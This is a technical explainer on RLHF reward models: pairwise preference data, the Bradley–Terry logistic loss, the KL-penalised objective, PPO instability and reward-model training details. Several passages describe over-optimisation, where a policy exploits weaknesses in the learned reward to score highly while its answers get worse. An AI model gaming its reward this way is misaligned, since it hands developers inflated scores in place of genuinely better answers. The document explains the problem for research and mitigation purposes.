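# Reward models trained on pairwise human preferences, and why PPO is unstable when it optimises them

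## The three stages of learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they pick. They fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score new answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The standard algorithm for this last step has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has a reputation for unstable training runs.

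### Tokens, policies and gradient steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000 of them, a probability of coming next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The user's text is the prompt, and the whole answer is the completion. The probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call a distribution over possible actions a policy, and in RLHF "the policy" means the language model being trained.

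Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. They then compute its gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change as each parameter changes. A gradient step changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient norm is the size of this list of rates, and engineers monitor it to see how strongly the loss on each batch of data responds to changes in the parameters.

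### One prompt, followed through

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example prompt in which a user is panicking about a presentation they must give tomorrow. A model that has only been through pretraining has been trained only to predict the next token of mostly web text. It may well continue the user's message or add more messages like it, because web pages tend to continue that way.

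The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a good answer to the prompt, and gradient steps raise the probability of each token in that answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with about 13,000 training prompts to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The resulting model answers the panicking user instead of imitating one. Developers keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, for later use.

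To train the reward model, developers have the supervised model write two completions to the same prompt, and a labeller chooses the one they prefer. For example, if the user is nervous about a presentation, one completion might briskly tell them to practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while the other opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. The labeller might choose the sympathetic one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, to give a single score to a prompt and completion. A logistic loss trains the network to score each chosen completion above the rejected one.

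In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes a new completion for a prompt, and the reward model scores it in place of human labellers. The algorithm makes the completion's tokens more probable if the score is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. The policy then writes more completions and the cycle repeats. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this stage, with no human labels.

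This last stage gets less detailed feedback than supervised fine-tuning, which affects its stability. A written demonstration supplies a target for every token, but the reward model scores only the finished completion, so the score does not show which of several hundred tokens raised or lowered it. The algorithm has to use the completions the policy sampled to estimate which parameter change would raise the average score.

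### Why people compare answers and do not grade them

Asking people which of two answers is better leaves less room for inconsistency than asking them for marks out of ten. Each mark would carry more information than a comparison, but people use scales differently, and the same person's marking may drift over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what they preferred. Their contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. People can also recognise the better result without necessarily being able to produce it themselves.

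But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the choices the reward model predicts. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Comparisons also reflect the preferences of particular people rather than of humans in general. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, and wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of those labellers and of the researchers who instructed them.

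### The objective and its penalty

If $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ a completion, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, the reinforcement learning stage seeks

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

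The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term inside the brackets is the average score of the policy's completions. The second is the KL penalty, built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) gives this objective as common to PPO and to GRPO, a newer relative of PPO.

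Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between answers from supervised models, so its scores are most reliable for similar text. A policy that moves away from such text can find completions that score highly even though they read badly, a problem called over-optimisation. The penalty discourages this movement and also protects the fluency and knowledge the policy gained in earlier training.

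As a simple example of this trade-off, suppose only two completions exist, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy writes the better completion 73% of the time. Its average reward is 1.73 and it incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a net of 1.62. A policy that always wrote the better completion would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 1.31, which is less than the 1.5 the reference model gets with no penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes the better completion more than 99.99% of the time.

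The general solution, which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, use to analyse PPO, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential applies to the reward model's errors as well as its accurate scores. If the model overrates a completion by 0.5, the odds of that completion rise by a factor of 1.6 when $\beta=1$ and about 148 when $\beta=0.1$. Srivastava and Aggarwal count this amplification of error among the sources of instability. It is a property of the optimum itself and does not come from noisy gradients.

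The usual PPO implementation applies the penalty to each token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gave it 0.1, the reward is reduced by $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model did, the reward increases. The reward model's score is added once, at the end of the completion. PPO also trains a value network to predict the final reward from a partial completion. Training therefore involves four large networks, of which the policy and the value network change at the same time while the reference model and the reward model stay fixed.

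### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Before 2017, researchers had spent years training small systems from human ratings and comparisons. That year, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment and spent at most about five hours on any task. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

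That work differed from later work in two ways. Instead of PPO, it used A2C for the games and TRPO, PPO's direct predecessor, for the robots. It also kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, so the reward model could adjust to new behaviour. The team found that this continuing feedback stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, for tasks such as continuing a text in a given style. Lambert traces many of the field's current terms, including "reward model" and "KL distance", to their paper. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation in 2020, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the broad mix of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times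 as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Developers can repeat the comparison and reinforcement learning stages in a loop, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used answers from the supervised models. OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

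### Where the method stands in late 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, a program checks the answer, for example by matching a number or running software tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and keeping learned reward models for work such as open-ended helpfulness, where no program can decide what is correct.

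Laboratories' own accounts mostly fit that rule. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final training stage that uses only checked rewards. A program could check the answer to every training prompt, so the developers did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". According to Lambert, the last round of training for DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, R1, combined checked reasoning problems with preference-trained reward models for general requests. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them into one model by distillation. According to Kili Technology, a data vendor, DeepSeek also replaced V4's single-number reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to check, which reduced the need for human annotation. If so, even the tasks left to RLHF no longer rely entirely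 on reward models like InstructGPT's.

Outsiders can't say exactly how common PPO still is, because the developers of the leading models don't publish full recipes. Srivastava and Aggarwal's June 2026 survey calls it the predominant method for RLHF. But Mellum 2 and DeepSeek-V4 both used forms of GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the value network with a comparison between completions for the same prompt. Lambert describes a broader move towards simpler algorithms and notes that many reasoning recipes have no KL penalty. Other developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. PPO therefore seems to be the reference method for preference-trained rewards, but no longer the default for everything else.

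This shift makes the evidence on instability harder to interpret, because much recent experimental work uses automatically checked answers. Findings from that work about sampling noise or the clipped update may well carry over to RLHF, but a finding that the reward causes no trouble probably won't. A checker that compares a number with the right answer does not make the mistakes a reward model makes.

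### What an unstable run looks like

Engineers call a run unstable when they see any of the following on their monitors:

- The average reward climbs for a while, then collapses within a few updates and does not recover.
- The gradient norm spikes to many times its usual size.
- Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the order of the data and the sampling of tokens) end up with clearly different results.
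- The policy's text degenerates into loops, stock answers or strings that are not language.

Over-optimisation can look quite different from instability. The reward may rise smoothly, with stable gradients, while the answers get worse. Degenerate text can occur with either problem, so it helps to check whether the reward was rising or falling when the text broke down.

The usual explanation for unstable runs is gradient variance, meaning that the estimated gradient changes a lot from one random sample of completions to another. Lambert attributes this to the small number of completions used for each estimate, while Srivastava and Aggarwal point to rewards that arrive only at the end of a completion. The explanation is plausible because a bad sample produces a bad update, and the damaged policy then generates the completions for the next update. It would also explain why results depend on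 the random seed.

But gradient variance may not be what makes PPO unstable, because PPO already contains remedies for it. The value network is meant to reduce the variance, the clipped update is meant to limit the damage from any single batch, and the same survey that describes the noise recommends PPO for its stability. These remedies may be too weak, or the instability may come from a value network that predicts badly, from the clipping itself, or from the offset, scale and errors of the reward. If sampling noise is the cause, averaging over more completions should make training more stable, but averaging won't correct a reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer.

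## The Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

When a reward model overrates some kind of answer, the fault may lie in the labels or in the rule that turned them into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual rule in *Biometrika* in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons, and statisticians have since used it to rank sports teams.

### From strengths to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$. When a judge compares A with B, the probability of choosing A is A's share of their combined strength:

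$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}.$$

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so reward modelling works with the logarithms of the strengths. Writing $r=\ln p$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

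Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compared these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists a set of assumptions that produces the logistic curve. Each completion has a fixed true value. Each labeller misjudges that value by some personal error, then picks whichever completion looks better. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. Normally distributed errors give a slightly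 different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic version's popularity to better fit and easier mathematics, so the choice of curve does not follow from how people make judgements.

A preference dataset holds $n$ prompts $x_i$, each with a chosen completion $y_{w,i}$ and a rejected one $y_{l,i}$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset under a reward model with parameters $\theta$ is

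$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Maximum likelihood means choosing the $\theta$ that makes this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss. Each pair then contributes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}\big),$$

which is the logistic loss. Lambert warns that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and let $d$ be the score difference. The average probability of the observed choices is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\sigma(d)$, which keeps rising as $d$ grows, so maximising it would lead to the conclusion that A always wins. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method with no separate reward model, uses the same logistic loss with scores computed from the policy's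 own probabilities.

### How hard each pair pulls

Write $\Delta=r_w-r_l$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so the slope of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which equals $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\sigma(r_l-r_w)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_w-\nabla_\theta r_l\big).$$

A descent step moves against this gradient, raising the chosen completion's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front is the probability that the model currently assigns to the choice the labeller did not make.

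| Score difference $r_w-r_l$ | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. This corrects the model's mistakes, but it also amplifies labelling errors, because a careless click on an obvious pair gets a weight close to 1. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the labels stay fixed while the reward model trains. The policy gradient that PPO later estimates has neither property.

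### Three fits by hand

In the earlier example of the user who is nervous about a presentation, let A be the sympathetic answer and B the brisk one. If three of four labellers choose A, the loss is $-3\ln\sigma(d)-\ln\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is A's reward minus B's. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d)=\tfrac34$, so the fitted difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

If all four choose A, the loss is $4\ln(1+e^{-d})$. This is 0.027 at $d=5$ and 0.0002 at $d=10$, and it keeps falling as $d$ grows, so no finite difference maximises the likelihood. Statisticians call such data separable. This is common in reward-model datasets because labellers often judge a pair only once, so the preferred response wins every comparison in that pair. In practice the scores stay finite because a single network scores every pair with the same parameters, and labels on similar pairs conflict. Regularisation (a penalty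 on large parameters) and stopping training early also help.

A third answer, C, only tells the user to stop worrying. Labellers choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each in three comparisons out of four. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. With these scores, the model predicts 68%, 68% and 82% for the three pairs, although the observed rate is 75% for each.

The mismatch arises because the model puts all three answers on one scale, where differences add up. If A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, then A must lead C by 2.20, which means a 90% win rate. The labellers preferred A to C only 75% of the time. Their majority ranking is clearly A, B, C, but no set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairs.

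At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, A won six of its eight comparisons, and its predicted total is $4\times0.68+4\times0.82=6$. The fit may still get an answer's record against any one opponent wrong, which matters a lot once labellers disagree with each other.

### A free offset and a fixed scale

Comparisons leave the zero point of the scores free, and they leave it free separately for every prompt. Take any function $f$ of the prompt alone and define a new reward $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so

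$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)+f(x)-r(x,y_l)-f(x)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding an offset $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ leaves it unchanged for every pair. A reward model could score every answer to a coding question near 5 and every poem near −3 without increasing the loss, because no pair contains responses to different prompts. The value of $f$ is therefore an accident of the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the course of training. The offset does enter PPO's gradient estimates, where it can add noise.

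Changing the scale of the scores, by contrast, changes the predictions. Doubling the scores turns a difference of 1.10 into 2.20 and a prediction of 75% into 90%, which can be tested against the data. The amount of noise in the labels fixes the scale. Sun and colleagues show that if the labellers' errors have spread $b$, the choice probability is $\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)/b\big)$. Only the ratio can be estimated from the data, and the usual convention sets $b$ to 1.

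Reward differences therefore reflect agreement among labellers as much as the quality of the answers. If one team of labellers picks A over B 75% of the time and a more careful team does so 95% of the time, the fitted differences are 1.10 and 2.94 for the same two answers. The coefficient $\beta$ weighs the KL penalty against reward in these units, so a value that worked with the first team's reward model would hold the policy back much less with the second's. On separable data, the labels set no upper limit on these differences, so their scale depends on regularisation and the length of training.

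### Ties, careless answers and rankings

Labellers don't always pick a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses human votes on pairs of model answers, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the labeller could not compare and treated a tie as half a win for each side, which gives the loss $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ and pulls the two scores together. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for rating answers about scientific literature, duplicates every vote and counts half the tied votes for each side, which is equivalent. A "both are bad" vote is harder to use because it carries information about absolute quality, while the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

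Carelessness needs a separate fix. Under the plain model, the chance of a wrong label shrinks towards zero as the difference in quality grows, but people click the wrong button at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

$$0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05.$$

Predictions now stay between 5% and 95%. If a pair is mislabelled and the model scores the rejected completion 10 points higher, the plain loss gives the pair a weight of almost 1, while the modified loss gives it less than 0.001. The drawback is that the same win rate now implies a larger difference in reward. A 75% win rate implies a difference of 1.25 instead of 1.10, and a win rate of 95% or more implies an infinite one.

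Labellers can also rank several completions at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by supposing that the labeller picks the best of all $K$ items, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}.$$

When only $K=2$ items are ranked, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability $\tfrac47\times\tfrac23$, or about 38%.

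InstructGPT's developers used a simpler method. According to Lambert, their labellers ranked four to nine completions per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs (6 to 36 of them), which they batched together to limit overfitting. Treating those pairs as independent is not quite right, because it gives some probability to outcomes that no ranking can produce, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the three-item example, such outcomes get 18% of the probability. The six possible rankings share the other 82%, including 36% for the ranking A, B, C.

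Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting full rankings both converge on the true reward when it is a linear function of known features. Fitting full rankings uses the data more efficiently when there is plenty of it. Starling-7B, an early open model trained with RLHF, used a full-ranking loss. Splitting rankings into pairs is still a reasonable approximation and doesn't seem to cause major problems.

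### What the statistical guarantees promise

For pairwise comparisons, Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the fitted parameters. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ (leaving out a small regularisation term):

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The bound also depends on $\gamma$, the slope of the logistic function at the largest score the model allows. This slope shrinks quickly as that score grows, because labels on lopsided pairs nearly always agree and so give little information about the size of the gap. If scores can reach 6 instead of 2, achieving the same bound takes about 1,800 times as many comparisons. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the bound covers error only along directions in which the compared completions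 differed. If no labeller saw a pair that differed in some trait, the bound guarantees nothing about how the model scores that trait.

The second catch can make a policy worse. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the policy that always takes the highest-scoring action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain. An action that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high score by chance, and a policy that maximises the score will pick it. If a pessimistic version lowers the scores of actions the data cover poorly, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They take this as theoretical support for the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model.

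Preference datasets for reward models usually contain few comparisons per completion. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, is closer to the setting Bradley and Terry had in mind. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A reward-model dataset with $N$ completions typically has $N/2$ comparisons, so each completion appears once. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. If every completion had its own free score, no pair would be linked to any other, and the fitted difference between the two scores in each pair would be infinite.

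Computing scores from features lets comparisons between some items inform the scores of others. In 1973 Springall made each item's score a weighted sum of its known characteristics, which turns the problem into logistic regression on the differences between two items' characteristics. A reward model does the same with features that a language model has learned. If people consistently prefer sympathetic answers to brisk ones across thousands of prompts, the model can use that pattern to score a sympathetic answer that nobody has compared with another.

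Sun and colleagues proved that this works as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Their reward model is a small neural network whose input is a fixed embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model summarises a text. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and very lopsided comparisons are rare, the network's score differences converge on the true ones. However, the guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions and $k$ reflects the smoothness of the reward and the rarity of lopsided pairs. With $d=2{,}000$ and $k=4$, a million comparisons reduce that factor by less than 3%. Reward models evidently learn much faster than this, presumably because human preferences depend on far fewer than 2,000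 features, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### Is the right order enough?

The Bradley–Terry model is meant to give correct probabilities, but Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put completions in the true order, a property they call order consistency. Stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores still leaves the best completion on top. They also show that a model that matches noisy labels closely enough will mostly match the true order too.

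Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-$N$ sampling, where software draws $N$ completions and keeps the one with the highest score. In PPO with a KL penalty, the distances between scores matter too. Suppose two reward models score the same three completions 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 20. The order is identical, but with $\beta=1$, the best policy under the first model multiplies the odds of the top completion over the middle one by 2.7, and under the second by about 180 million. Distances matter whenever an algorithm averages rewards or weighs them against a penalty, and RLHF does both.

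If the reward only needs to rank completions, a simpler method is enough. Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label each chosen completion 1 and each rejected completion 0, and train a classifier of any standard type to predict the label from one completion at a time. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward, which estimates how likely a completion is to be preferred to a random alternative.

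*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version, compares the methods in more than 12,000 runs. The team used six base models, two public datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, and existing reward models in place of human labellers. They varied the label error rate from 5% to 38% and judged each reward model by how much best-of-500 sampling with it improved the answers. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

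This is decent evidence that the classifier is a serious option, especially since human labels are probably wrong more than 10% of the time. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) repeats the conclusion. But the simulated labellers chose according to a logistic function of the true reward difference, so the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly. Where the Bradley–Terry models did worse, the cause must have been how the models learned from limited, noisy data. The experiment didn't test how either method performs when the assumption fails. The team also didn't run PPO, which would have taken too much computation at that scale and, they noted, is less stable. It is still unknown whether the classifier's differently shaped scores would make PPO runs better or worse.

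In the same experiments, having the simulated labellers compare answers to different prompts gave better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. One model's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality and so hard to tell apart, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more. Comparing across prompts would also remove most of the free offset, since it ties the scores of different prompts together. It is less clear that people could make such comparisons. A reward model can score a poem and a bug fix on a common scale, but a labeller asked which is better may have no sensible answer.

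### When one score cannot describe the preferences

A model that gives each completion a single score can't represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each of those preferences holds in three comparisons out of four, every completion wins half its comparisons overall, so the fitted model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 75%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a labeller might go by accuracy when two answers differ in their facts and by tone when they don't.

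It is hard to say how often this happens with people. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples of chatbots in Arena data where the first beat the second and the second beat the third by majority vote. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of them. Some of the other 23% could be due to small numbers of votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also tested the one-score rule on Arena votes and linked its failures to how similar the two models' answers were. That is a little worrying for reward models, whose training pairs often come from one model answering the same prompt twice. But both studies score whole chatbots across many prompts, and scores for single completions may behave differently.

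The evidence is clearer for language models, which now often stand in for human labellers. Bradley–Terry implies that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this on language models' choices and rejected it in nearly every case. In one set of moral dilemmas, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

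Disagreement between labellers is probably the bigger problem, because it arises even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The fit reproduces total wins, so B gets the highest score, 0.31 above A. The model therefore predicts that labellers choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

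Ranking options by their average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks completions this way. The outcome has some justification, since 40% of labellers rank A last and none rank B last. But a developer who minimises the logistic loss has adopted a voting rule, probably without meaning to, and the result depends on which completions are in the data. Without C, A would have ranked first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that labellers who know how the aggregation works may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

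More pairwise data won't show whether labellers are split into groups, because a 60–40 vote on a pair looks the same whether two groups disagree or every labeller is unsure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying different types of labeller requires rankings of at least three answers. A smaller fix is to reweight the loss, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that suitable weights can make the fitted ranking agree with majority votes whenever those votes form a consistent ranking.

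*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a list of numbers for each completion, and computes the preference between two completions from both lists. With two numbers each, completions can be placed around a circle so that each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. On datasets built to contain such cycles, this model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

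The gains for trained policies are doubtful. In the final round of one experiment, policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter version won 41.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 38.6% for Bradley–Terry. Their answers were also 65% longer, and after a correction for length the new method's win rate was slightly lower, at 39.0% against 40.4%.

Newer proposals keep more of the Bradley–Terry model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that a single score can describe and a cyclic remainder. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a probabilistic reward that includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines the logistic loss with direct ratings of several qualities, and proves that more accurate ratings tighten a bound on errors in ranking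 pairs.

A fully general preference model is harder to use with PPO, which needs one number for each completion. Zhang and colleagues get that number by averaging a completion's preference scores against other completions sampled from a policy. If that policy is the one being trained, the same completion can receive a different reward from one update to the next, because the completions it is compared with change. A Bradley–Terry reward model may have errors, but it gives a completion the same reward throughout PPO training.

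## Training the reward model and checking it

Developers build a Bradley–Terry reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, usually a copy of the supervised model. The original layer takes the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far, and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The new layer, called a reward head, converts the hidden state into one number. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the reward head needs about 4,096 weights, while the original layer needs about 200 million. Nearly everything the reward model can recognise in an answer therefore depends on the copied network, whose parameters also change during training.

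The network computes a hidden state at every token from the text up to that point. Only the hidden state at the end-of-text token covers the whole completion, so the software reads the score there. For each labelled pair, it runs the prompt with each completion through the same network, subtracts the rejected completion's score from the chosen one's, and computes the logistic loss from the difference. The loss takes one line in Lambert's example code, and most of the practical work is preparing the data.

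### Settings from an open reproduction

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and published their code. They trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the following settings:

- one pass (an epoch) through 92,858 labelled pairs
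- 64 pairs per gradient step, which makes about 1,450 steps
- a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, of $3\times10^{-6}$, falling along a cosine curve
- random starting weights for the head, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state

The last setting keeps the initial scores at a reasonable size. A sum of 4,096 random terms is typically about 64 times as large as one term, so dividing the weights by 64 cancels the increase.

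The head can produce a number at any token, but only the last one is a valid score. The loss doesn't use the earlier ones, so they are not scores for partial answers. For one summary, the outputs began at −4.87, stayed negative for nearly the whole text and reached 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with every policy and reward model they trained. A completion cut off at the length limit has no end-of-text token and so no valid score. In PPO, such completions get a fixed reward of −1.

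The zero point of the scores varied a lot between seeds, as expected, because the loss does not depend on it. On the validation set, the average score of the 2.8-billion-parameter models was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. The spread of scores within a run varied much less between seeds, averaging 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore added a constant to the head after training so that the human-written summaries scored zero on average. InstructGPT's developers did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. But a single constant can't remove an offset that differs from prompt to prompt.

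### InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,000 training prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones. If a prompt has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can update the network on the same text eight times.

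They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each of the nine answers once, the software computes all 36 losses from those scores, and their average contributes to one update. This took much less computation and gave better accuracy and a lower loss on held-out data. Averaging also gives every prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

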